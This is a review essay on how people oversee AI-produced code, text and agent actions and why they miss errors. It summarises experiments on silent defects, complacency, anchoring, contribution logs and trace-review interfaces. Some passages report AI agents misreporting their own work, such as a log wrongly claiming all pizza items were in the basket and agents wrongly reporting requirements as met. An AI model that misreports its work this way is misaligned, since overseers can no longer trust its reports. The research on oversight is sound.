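In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested whether believed authorship affects how often people accept incorrect code. Their 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed revision that was either correct or incorrect and was labelled as written by a human or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. People accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex, regardless of the label.

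This is the best evidence against the idea that labels change how well people find errors, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. If the groups were of equal size, about 96 people per label judged an incorrect revision. A study that small would usually fail to detect a real difference of ten percentage points in how often people accepted the revision. For the clinic report, a difference of that size could mean one more missed error in every ten.

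Two smaller studies found effects. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Huang and others in which 37 students reviewed changes labelled as coming from a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted fewer of the changes labelled as the machine's, but the difference was small and the machine was a repair tool from before the era of language models. This greater strictness helps only if the rejected changes were bad. In a laboratory study by Tang and others, 28 students repaired code written by a language model. Those who knew the code's source put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better on some measures. This fits the idea that a correct belief about authorship improves the search for errors, but the sample was small.

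Several differences between the studies may explain why people report a strictness that the larger experiments don't find. The surveys asked the same people about both kinds of author, one after the other, which invites them to compare the two and perhaps give the answer that sounds respectable. The surveys also asked about changes that an AI had mostly written, often with nobody clearly responsible for them. An experienced reviewer with one short piece of code may read it the same way whatever its label. At Microsoft, 98% of the participants themselves used AI to write code, so they learned little from the label that they would not have assumed.

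### Leaving the flaw in on purpose

People may also see or suspect a flaw in a text and accept it, whereas the discussion so far assumes that they leave errors in because they fail to find them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write short paragraphs about political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version from the writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writer could edit that version until it reflected their opinion. Writers edited it only 23% of the time, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases they preferred the AI's version to their own.

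Readers who did not know how the paragraphs had been written rated the writers as more extreme, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8, when they read the AI's versions. Most writers had said they would not want to seem more extreme. None of the writers had misattributed the text, because they had watched the AI produce it minutes earlier.

In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning before editing, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. Writers may have accepted the distortion in order to get a clearer and better-informed paragraph.

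If the analyst makes that sort of trade-off, a perfect record of who wrote what would not help. She would know that the chatbot had overstated the case about rents, but would leave the overstatement in because the paragraph reads well.

The warnings don't settle the matter, because a writer who learns that AI tends to exaggerate still has to notice when a particular paragraph does. An average shift of 4.5 points across thousands of paragraphs is hard to see in any one of them. A warning might lower a writer's threshold for calling a paragraph distorted, but it doesn't help the writer tell which paragraphs are. In the main study, writers who preferred the AI's version said about half the time that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did. In those cases, they don't seem to have thought they were giving up accuracy for style. They may even have been right, because the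 researchers measured distortion against the writers' own paragraphs, and someone who writes hesitantly can hold a firm opinion.

A third study gives the trade-off some support. The researchers had the AI write several versions and automatically selected the one they expected to distort the writer's stance least. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI's paragraph only 49% of the time, down from 59%. The selected versions also made writers seem less clear and less confident, qualities that people liked. So writers do give up other things they value when they get a more accurate paragraph, whether or not they realise it. The stakes were also low, since nobody would hold these writers to their paragraphs, whereas the analyst has to sign her report.

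### The missing experiment

None of these experiments gave people AI-made content, varied whether they believed it was their own, and counted the errors they found. The logic experiments varied who people believed had written their own arguments, while the label experiments varied who they believed had produced strangers' work. Li and Daems (2025) studied revision itself in *Does the perceived source of a translation (NMT vs. HT) impact student revision quality?*, but with 16 student translators, too few to settle the question. They also compared a machine with another person, not with the reviser.

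The experiment would need two sessions. In the first, participants would write several short reports with a chatbot. A week later, they would check a report whose key passages all came from the chatbot, with an error planted in half of them. Some errors should be ones that only a reader can catch because automatic checks miss them, like the silent defects in agent-written code. A note beside each passage would attribute it at random to the participant, a colleague or the chatbot, or give no author. The false notes would need ethical approval and a full explanation afterwards, as in the choice-blindness studies.

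Researchers would record which passages people opened, how long they spent on them and whether they called them faulty. They could then tell whether a "yours" note makes people skip passages. If people read the passages but miss more errors, researchers could use d′ to check whether they have become less able to tell faulty passages from sound ones, and the criterion to check whether they have become more reluctant to object. At the end, participants would say who they thought had written each passage. The main analysis should still include everyone, grouped by the note they saw rather than by whether they believed it, to avoid the selection problem in the logic experiments.

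Two additions would address the rival explanations. Half of the participants could reword the chatbot's passages in the first session while the others paste them in unchanged, to separate familiarity with the wording from belief about its author. The researchers could also pay some participants for each error they correctly report, while others only decide whether to approve the report. If people find the errors when paid to but otherwise approve the report, they are making a trade-off. If the "yours" note lowers detection even when participants are paid per error, the false belief itself is impairing the search.

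Such a study would need nearly 400 independent judgements of faulty passages for each kind of note to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of faults people catch. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. By comparison, the two logic experiments together had 113 arguments for wrong answers from people who missed the switch.

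## Why people who supervise AI feel thorough and still miss defects

Many people who supervise AI know exactly which part of the work it did. If a programmer tells a coding agent (an AI system that writes and edits code by itself) to add a feature, she has no reason to think she wrote the code. But she can still overrate the agent or her own checking, and she can miss defects for reasons unrelated to either mistake.

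### Does sharing control weaken attention?

One explanation is that people have a weaker sense of agency, or feeling of control over an outcome, when someone else could also have acted. They may then pay less attention to the outcome and miss errors. This idea builds on diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because others could step in, as when bystanders at an accident each leave it to the others to help. *Social Agency as a continuum* proposes that a reduced sense of agency may underlie both bystanders' inaction and social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into shared tasks.

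Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond self-serving bias*, recorded people's brain activity while they took actions with outcomes that varied in how bad they were. When another person could have acted instead, participants reported less agency over the outcome, even though it was always obvious who had caused it. The feedback-related negativity, a brain signal that follows news of an outcome, was also weaker, which suggests that they monitored the outcome less.

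*Losing Control in Social Situations* (Beyer, Sidarus and colleagues, 2018) reports a brain-imaging study of 20 people playing a similar game. Participants watched a balloon inflate towards a pin. They lost up to 30 points for stopping it, usually fewer if they waited longer, and 80 or more if it burst. In half the trials, a co-player could also stop the balloon, in which case the participant lost nothing. The researchers analysed only the trials in which the participant had stopped it. Participants rated their control about half a point lower on an eight-point scale when the co-player could have acted. The scans only partly supported the idea of weaker monitoring. Visual areas responded more to outcomes when participants played alone, but the expected difference in prefrontal areas did not appear.

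Machines can also lower people's ratings of their own control. Ciardo, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution of intentional agency towards robots reduces one's own sense of agency*, replaced the co-player with a small robot. People felt less control when the robot could have stopped the balloon, and the drop was about as large as with a human partner. An air pump that could affect the balloon in the same way, but only passively, did not lower their ratings.

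A partner without a body can also weaken people's feeling of control. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) told people that a virtual partner called Bobby, a smiling face on the screen, could also stop a growing circle. On a scale of 1 to 100, ratings of control fell from 68.7 to 63.5 in one experiment and from 71.6 to 62.0 in another. They did not fall significantly when Bobby could only watch. Intentional binding, the disputed timing measure, became stronger with Bobby, although a weaker feeling of agency should make it weaker.

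These lower ratings may be partly accurate. If a participant had not pressed the key, Bobby might have, so her press made less difference than it would have if she were alone. The results also provide little evidence about performance. In the first experiment, participants stopped the circle on 68% of trials with Bobby and 82% without him, but Bobby stopped some circles before they could. In the imaging study, fewer balloons burst when there was a co-player.

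These participants saw their score after every trial and were not searching for errors, whereas a programmer has to look for defects without any signal that they exist. A weaker brain response to lost points might accompany a less careful search for bugs, but these experiments did not test that.

### Complacency needs only a reliable machine

Automation complacency is a simpler explanation. People monitor a system less once it has worked well for a while, whether or not they feel less in control. For example, someone may stop testing a smoke alarm because it has always worked, even though it never took over any of her tasks.

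Research on human inspectors fits better with complacency than with shared control as the main cause of reduced attention. Shared control would make people pay less attention whenever a partner could act, even a bad partner, while complacency would make their effort depend on how good the partner has been. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people are more likely to loaf when their partner performs well. Earlier studies found no loafing with moderately reliable partners, and a poor partner can make people work harder.

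Coding agents add problems of their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes approval fatigue, in which users confirm so many requests from an agent that they stop paying close attention to them. People who only watch also lose track of what the system is doing, which makes it harder to step in. The paper also argues that long use of AI erodes the skills that oversight requires. It is a position paper that draws on research from many fields, and it does not test how quickly those skills erode in people who oversee agents.

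### The price of overrating the machine

Reducing one's effort when a machine is good can be sensible. The mistake is to reduce it by more than the machine's ability justifies. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, built a mathematical model of this choice. A worker sets up a project, an AI attempts it, and the worker spends time t reviewing and correcting the result. The probability of success is:

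P(success) = 1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here s is the AI's scale, and α is how much scale improves its performance on this kind of task. The AI fails with probability e^(−αs), and the worker then fails to correct the error with probability e^(−t). The project fails only if both happen, so its probability of failure is the product of the two.

The worker has C hours in total and needs t₀ hours to set up each project. The expected number of successful projects is therefore:

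R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C / (t + t₀)

More review makes each project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. The best review time t satisfies t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t), and is zero once αs reaches ln(1 + t₀). Workers know s but have to guess α, and they review too little if their guess is too high.

Suppose a worker has 100 hours, each project takes four hours to set up, and the AI alone would get half the projects right. The worker chooses the review time that would be best if their belief about the AI were true.

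| Worker's belief about the AI's success rate | Review per project | Successful projects | Failed projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI available | 1.9 hours | 14.4 | 2.4 |
| 20% (underrates it) | 1.7 hours | 16.0 | 1.6 |
| 50% (correct) | 1.1 hours | 16.3 | 3.2 |
| 70% (overrates it) | 0.5 hours | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| 80% (overrates it more) | None | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A worker who overrates the AI by 30 percentage points, believing it is right 80% of the time, stops reviewing and completes fewer projects successfully than someone without AI. Underrating it by the same amount leads a worker to spend about half an hour per project on unnecessary review, but loses them less than half a successful project overall.

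Qi and Wang also show that if workers overrate the AI strongly enough, a better AI can reduce their output over some range, because they cut their effort by more than the improvement justifies. Qi and Wang call this the scaling paradox. If workers underrate the AI, upgrades still help, but more slowly.

The model treats a failed project as worth nothing, but in practice an approved failure can do harm. In the example, even the worker with the correct belief lets through more failures than the one without AI, and the worker who underrates the AI lets through the fewest. If failures do enough harm, some distrust of the AI may therefore be useful, even though it is mistaken. Qi and Wang draw the related conclusion that employers prefer more review per project than workers choose, because employers pay for every use of the AI.

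Experience may not correct workers' beliefs, because AI systems change every few months and perform differently on different tasks. People may also learn whether a recommendation was right only when they follow it. In the model, more time spent on review always improves the result in the same way, but real reviewers can spend an hour on checks that could never expose the error.

### Thirty-six programmers and defects that passed the tests

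Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched people oversee a coding agent on six short Python tasks. Most of the 36 participants described their Python skills as intermediate. They had to use the agent, and they could read, edit and run its code or ask it questions. Their work had to pass automatic checks before they handed it in. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was correct.

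Each participant did two tasks in each of three conditions:

- **No defect:** the agent's code was correct and passed the checks.
- **Silent defect:** the code was wrong but passed the checks.
- **Visible failure:** the code was wrong and failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem.

In one task, the agent had to calculate what gym members owed. The silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. In another, the agent had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also merged classes when one ended exactly as the next began.

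The researchers distinguished three kinds of oversight that people often lump together. Perceived oversight is how well participants thought they had checked, measured by ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what they did, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% for the timetable to 75% for the refunds, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The rate also rose with self-rated skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Frequent users of AI agents were not detectably better or worse at catching defects, so the study gives no sign of the erosion of skills that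 Mitchell and colleagues fear, though it was too small to rule it out.

For 34 of the 43 unresolved defects (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher for the defects they resolved, so they couldn't tell which solutions deserved less confidence. But they may not have been overconfident in general. Two thirds of the tasks had either correct code or an error that the checks exposed. If participants got all of those right in the end, about 80% of all their solutions were correct, and fairly high confidence was reasonable on average.

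Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. They averaged 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect but not the other, and they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they resolved. But people who generally rated themselves highly did not check more than others. A programmer who feels less thorough than usual should probably take another look, but her manager would learn little from comparing her rating with a colleague's.

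Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Those who found a defect then had to correct it and test the code again, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped them resolve the other defects. Participants gave their ratings afterwards, so finding a defect may also have made them feel that they had been thorough.

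### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply accepted the code. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks, they did at least one check beyond the required ones. The researchers traced each task to the point where checking failed:

| What happened in the unresolved tasks | Number |
|---|---|
| Participant ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Participant did only generic extra checks | 23 |
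| Participant tested for a different, plausible problem | 5 |
| Participant produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Generic checks included rerunning the supplied example and asking the agent to "check" its work. These were unlikely to reveal that the code ignored refunds. Even a sensible test with a cancelled charge would have missed the problem. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely or enter a charge and an equal refund, which should add up to zero.

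The clinic analyst could make the same mistake with a table of vacancies. If she adds up the columns again and gets the chatbot's total, she has confirmed the addition but not that the chatbot copied figures from the right year. She may still remember the whole table as checked.

The distinction between sensitivity and response criterion has limited use here. Someone whose tests cannot expose a defect has no evidence of it to weigh, so lowering her threshold for calling code faulty wouldn't help unless it also led her to run different tests. Dissanayake and colleagues don't report how often people raised false alarms on correct code, so we can't calculate d′ for the people who did see relevant evidence.

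Participants improved with practice or feedback. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them their first-round results. They did extra checks about as often in both rounds (92% and 91%), but recognised the defect more often in the second (54% of the time, up from 31%). One participant said that unexpectedly failing a task had made them suspect a trap. People at work may not get such a clear hint, and the study cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

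### After a visible failure

If complacency is part of the problem, an obvious failure should make people more careful for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

This fits the idea that one success is enough to restore trust, but there are good reasons for doubt. The group with a task in between had only six people. Participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39% of silent defects. If the extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about that level, not fallen to 9%. A correct result straight after a failure may be especially reassuring, but with 11 tasks, chance is at least as good an explanation. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding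 suggestive.

### Restricting the overseer's choices

Designers can try to prevent mistakes by removing bad options, but an overseer with little left to decide may feel less responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this with 274 people who monitored a delivery drone in ten simulated emergencies. In each one, they had seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or narrowed them to four, two or one. It always kept the correct one, except in the last emergency, where every action led to a crash.

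Participants with one available action felt less morally responsible than the others. They also felt that they had less causal influence and less understanding of the situation. There were no significant differences between the groups with two, four and six actions. (The abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results show a difference between the groups with one and six actions.)

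People with a single option were mostly right to feel less responsible. They could only accept or reject the AI's choice, and rejecting it could not save the drone. They had also made better decisions than the other groups in the first nine emergencies, so they had fewer mistakes to feel responsible for. The other groups may have overrated their influence on the last crash. None of their options would have prevented it, but they had no way of knowing that.

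The experiment measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they watched the drone, so it doesn't show that a weaker sense of responsibility makes overseers miss errors. It does suggest that designers can remove some bad options without making people feel less responsible. Doing so would have helped little here, because accuracy improved significantly only when a single option was left. With one option, the human contributed almost nothing, and a company that blamed them for a crash would be creating a moral crumple zone.

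### How developers oversee agents at work

Professional developers have more ways to prevent errors than the participants in these experiments had. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents. These users oversaw an agent by setting limits before giving it a task, planning the work with it, watching it as it ran and reviewing the result. A study that covers only the final review leaves out the other three. A developer who has agreed a detailed plan with the agent may have prevented errors that she would have struggled to find later.

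Some of the developers also treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which lets silent defects through. Mitchell and colleagues, who draw on the same interviews, add that developers assumed an agent would follow its plan, and that they became "cognitively distant from the code they must review". Such a developer knows that the agent wrote the code but doesn't know the code well enough to see what could be wrong with it.

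Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and all 17 were regular users, so the interviews cannot show how common these habits are. The interviews also relied on developers' accounts of their work and did not measure how many defects they missed.

### How much of this is misattribution?

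An overseer misjudges contributions if she thinks her checks would have caught errors they could not catch, or that the agent did its part better than it did. Knowingly skipping a check because it would take too long is not a misjudgment of this kind.

People do skip checks knowingly. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One knowingly accepted unchecked work and blamed a lack of discipline, not a lack of awareness. Others were less careful when a task was unimportant or time was short. In the experiment, one programmer put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes, and another accepted code because writing it independently would have taken too long. Clarifying who did what would not change such behavior much, because these people need more time or a better reason to check.

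Lack of skill explains other failures. In nine of the 43 unresolved tasks, participants had either produced evidence of the defect and misread it or recognised the defect and failed to fix it. Some people also accepted code they did not fully understand. Lack of skill can be hard to separate from misjudgement, because someone who doesn't know what could go wrong will also struggle to see that her tests are too weak.

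Participants were confident that their code worked despite most of the defects they left in, which is the best evidence that many of them misjudged something. Someone who knows she has barely checked the code should be unsure whether it works, unless she trusts the agent or the automatic checks. Some participants probably overrated their own checks. One ran the tests and the required checks, and assumed the solution was correct because they passed. Others may have considered their own checking weak but trusted the agent.

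The explanation based on a weaker feeling of agency has the least support, because Dissanayake and colleagues did not measure that feeling, and the studies that measured it involved no search for defects. The results fit complacency and overrating the agent more directly, but they don't show how much each contributed. A single rating of confidence in the finished code combines trust in the agent, in the automatic checks and in oneself. To separate these, researchers could ask participants how likely the agent's first version was to be right, and how likely their own tests were to expose an error if there was one.

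## Ways to restore a correct picture of who did what

A programmer who trusts weak tests needs better tests, and an analyst who has forgotten where a vacancy rate came from needs a record of its source. Neither remedy would help much with the other problem. Some researchers have judged remedies by counting the errors people found, while others only asked people how they felt about the work.

### Answering before the AI does

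A person can record an answer before seeing the AI's, which keeps the two judgements separate. She can also check the record later to see what she thought on her own.

People can make many more mistakes when they see a wrong suggestion before making their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and others in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

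*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the remedy on 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each X-ray. Eleven of them saw the AI's flags from the start. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses before revealing the flags, and could then revise their diagnoses.

| Measure | AI visible from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses that matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
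| AI-flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Median time per image | 152 seconds | 139 seconds |

(*Only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree.)

Those who answered first followed the AI slightly less, whether it was right or wrong. On these figures, answering first lowers accuracy by two points when the AI is right and raises it by four when the AI is wrong, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong on 6% of findings. The estimated effects are rough because the study was too small to detect modest differences in accuracy.

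Answering first took no extra time, but it may have made people less willing to change their minds. The radiologists changed their diagnosis on only about 5% of the findings where they disagreed with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate.

A larger trial also gives little reason to prefer either order. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) had 70 clinicians diagnose cases. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion before the clinicians gave theirs, 82% when it gave its opinion afterwards, and 75% with conventional resources. Working with the AI helped, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that the joint work did not prove better than the AI alone.

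The trial also showed a drawback of having the clinician answer first. The AI often repeated the clinician's opinion if it had seen it, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI came second and 3% of the time when it came first (The Brighter Side of News, *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*).

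In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published medical cases. When the researchers added a clinician's reasoning that lacked the correct diagnosis, the models included that diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was nearly 30 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. The models also repeated 32% of the clinician's suggestions that experts had rated as potentially fatal. That share fell to 5% when the researchers kept only the suggestions that recurred in more than half of 20 repeated runs.

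The analyst can avoid most of this by writing down her explanation for the clinic vacancies and keeping it out of the chat. If she has to share it, she could say she is unsure. In three of the models Lopez and colleagues tested, telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered the lost accuracy.

These experiments measured diagnoses, so they don't show whether writing down a first answer helps people remember who thought of what. It probably does, because the analyst could compare her dated note with the finished report. If she already blamed rents in the note, the chatbot's paragraph about rents may repeat her own idea.

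### Recording who wrote what

A contribution log records each party's input as the work happens. A chatbot transcript is already a crude log, because users can search it for each figure and see whose message contained it first. The analyst would find the vacancy rate in the chatbot's sixth reply and know that she hadn't looked it up. Such a search misses reworded ideas, a harder problem that CoTrace addresses.

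An imperfect log can still be useful. In the opening example, the analyst's 40 false memories led her to miss 4 errors on average. If she relied on a log that wrongly credited her with seven of the chatbot's claims, she would miss 0.7 on average.

Some writing tools mark authorship in the text itself. In the editor built for *Who Owns the Text?*, each AI suggestion appeared in light grey and turned black when the writer accepted it. This shows the writer what she is accepting, but the finished text looks the same throughout, so a week later she couldn't use it to tell which parts the AI wrote. An editor could keep the marking in a hidden layer for reviewers. The study measured ownership, effort and quality, so it can't show whether any kind of marking helps people find errors.

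Programmers can label a commit, which is a saved set of changes to code, as AI-assisted. Software can add the label automatically, but it applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines the AI wrote or whether the programmer reworked them. A similar label had no detectable effect on reviewers at Microsoft, so labels may be more useful for deciding which code gets a second review than for making reviewers more careful.

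### Fresh reviewers and planted errors

A colleague who took no part in the work has no false memories of writing it. She also provides a second chance to notice each error, but this helps less with errors that almost everyone misses. In the coding experiment, participants resolved 75% of the defects involving ignored refunds and 8% of those in the timetable. Two people working independently at those rates would between them resolve about 94% of the refund defects but only about 15% of the timetable defects.

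A second reviewer roughly doubles the work of checking, and each person may try less hard because the other is also checking. The colleague also doesn't know what the analyst meant to say, so she may miss a claim that is true but answers the wrong question.

The organisers can also hide who wrote each passage. Readers in the experiment with fallacious comments were much better at judging the reasoning when no author was named than when a human was named. But a reviewer who can't see the author marks can't concentrate on the chatbot's claims. The council could get both benefits if the analyst used the marks to choose which claims to check, then gave those claims to her colleague without the marks.

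Planted errors, also called seeded errors, test the checking itself. Someone inserts known mistakes into a copy of the work, the reviewer searches it, and the organiser then reveals which ones she missed. If planted and real errors are equally hard to find, the result also gives an estimate of how many real errors the work contained:

real errors in total ≈ real errors found × planted errors / planted errors found

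Suppose the analyst plants ten errors and her colleague finds six of them and four real ones. The estimated total is 4 × 10/6 = 6.7 real errors, so about three are still in the report. With only ten planted errors, the colleague's true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, which puts the total between about 5 and 15. The estimate is too low if the planted errors are more obvious than the real ones.

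The closest evidence that this kind of feedback helps also comes from the coding experiment. Participants resolved more silent defects after seeing their first results, though practice may explain some of the improvement. Their extra care after a visible failure may have faded quickly, so an organisation might have to keep planting errors. It also has to remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

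### Asking what would reveal a fault

Many participants in the coding experiment did extra checks that could not have exposed the defect. Before checking a claim, the reviewer could be prompted to name what she would expect to see if it were wrong. For the clinic vacancies, she might answer that a figure from the wrong year would differ from the latest official table. She would then look up that table instead of adding up the columns again. This takes about a minute per claim, and nobody seems to have tested whether it helps reviewers find errors.

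The closest study tested provocations, which are short critiques attached to an AI's suggestions. In *It makes you think*, Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 people an AI assistant for shortlisting charities to fund or films to watch. The AI proposed criteria for ranking the options, and half of the participants also saw a critique of each criterion, such as a warning that a detailed proposal doesn't guarantee success.

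In interviews and comments, some people who saw provocations questioned the criteria and thought of alternatives. But provocations did not significantly affect the similarity of people's shortlists, their trust, or their self-reported reflection. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity between two people's charity shortlists was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without. For film shortlists, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without.

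More varied shortlists might suggest that people were thinking for themselves, but the task had no right answers, so the study couldn't measure whether people found errors. Drosos and colleagues also found that the value of provocations depended on the urgency and importance of the task, the user's expertise and responsibility, and whether the user could act on the critique. General warnings about distorted text did not change what writers accepted, so a prompt may have to point to something the reader can check.

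### What people miss in an agent's trace

An AI agent that browses the web or writes code usually leaves a trace, a record of its steps and its reasons for them. The trace is the fullest account of the machine's contribution, but it may be too long to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors using traces from Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. They ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants.

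In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and used its standard display, a list of steps with summaries and screenshots. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out the savings from annual aquarium passes.

The errors were small but affected the results. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, and only two participants noticed. One participant added two side dishes to the pizza order and believed a log entry that all three items were in the basket, when only two were.

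The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a text with clickable citations explained its answer, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the specification. Participants took longest with the specification, and each design came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process looked reasonable, even though it had carried out one step incorrectly.

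For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant parts of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
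| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when they recognised a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) when they accepted a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

(The counts in the second and third rows follow from the published percentages and averages.)

With the new interface, people found errors about 40 seconds faster but didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two fewer false alarms. People also became more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, and were more confident about those answers (4.8) than about the errors they correctly recognised (4.2).

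With 12 participants, all of these differences are uncertain. The statistical interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero, and the one for the time saved on recognised errors includes it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks beside completed requirements may have reassured people too much. The researchers placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's trace, so a requirement could get a tick because the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A council using such a display would do better to tick only requirements that a person had verified.

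### Making people feel that the work is theirs

Some designers want people to feel more psychological ownership of AI-assisted work. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) reports an experiment in which 31 people wrote short stories unaided or prompted a model to write them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ownership 1.8 after a prompt of about three words, 3.9 after one of at least 50 words, 4.6 after one of at least 150 words, and 6.3 after writing the story themselves.

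Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, tried to get longer prompts without requiring them. Anyone who wanted to submit a short prompt had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. The 29 participants wrote longer prompts and felt more ownership than with an ordinary button, but also reported more effort and frustration. They always used the ordinary button first, so some of the change could be due to the order. In a second experiment, AI-generated suggestions made the prompts longer still but didn't raise ownership further.

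Neither study measured how well people find errors. More ownership could help if people take more care over work they regard as theirs, and Joshi and Vogel cite research that links ownership to feeling more responsible. But people may also defend what they own. In the experiments with disguised arguments, participants rejected far more of their own faulty reasoning when they believed it was a stranger's.

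Techniques also differ in whether they change the person's contribution or only their sense of ownership. Writers who gave longer prompts had some reason to feel more ownership, because their prompts contained more of the plot and the finished stories resembled them more closely. But in *Who Owns the Text?*, suggestions in a writer's own style raised the sense of ownership while the AI's share of the text went up. If the clinic analyst used such a tool, she could become surer that the report was hers as she wrote less of it. An employer who wants fewer errors should therefore not treat a stronger sense of ownership as a success.

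### Why records may mislead or backfire

A complete record of who did what doesn't settle who is responsible for it. Ye argues that a record can show where a judgement came from, but not whether anyone has understood and adopted it. A peer reviewer may legitimately use a criticism that a model suggested if she has examined it and can defend it. Ye proposes checkpoints at important judgements, where a named person must explain the reasoning, endorse it and take responsibility for correcting mistakes. This requires less paperwork than logging every prompt, but it depends on people being honest about what they understand. Nobody has tested whether it improves checking.

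Managers can also use logs to monitor employees or to judge how much "real" work they did. Employees who fear this may turn to private tools, so the official log understates AI use. If the analyst pasted a paragraph from a chatbot on her own phone into the report, the council's log would record it as her writing. Such a log could be worse than none, because reviewers would trust it.

Ye uses the phrase "dark forest of effort" for workplaces where people hide how they use AI because they could lose credit if they disclosed it. Colleagues see only each other's finished work, so they can't learn which uses are safe. Strict enforcement may make people more afraid to disclose. According to Ye, the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts in 2026 to find peer reviews that appeared to break a ban on AI, and rejected hundreds of submissions as a result.

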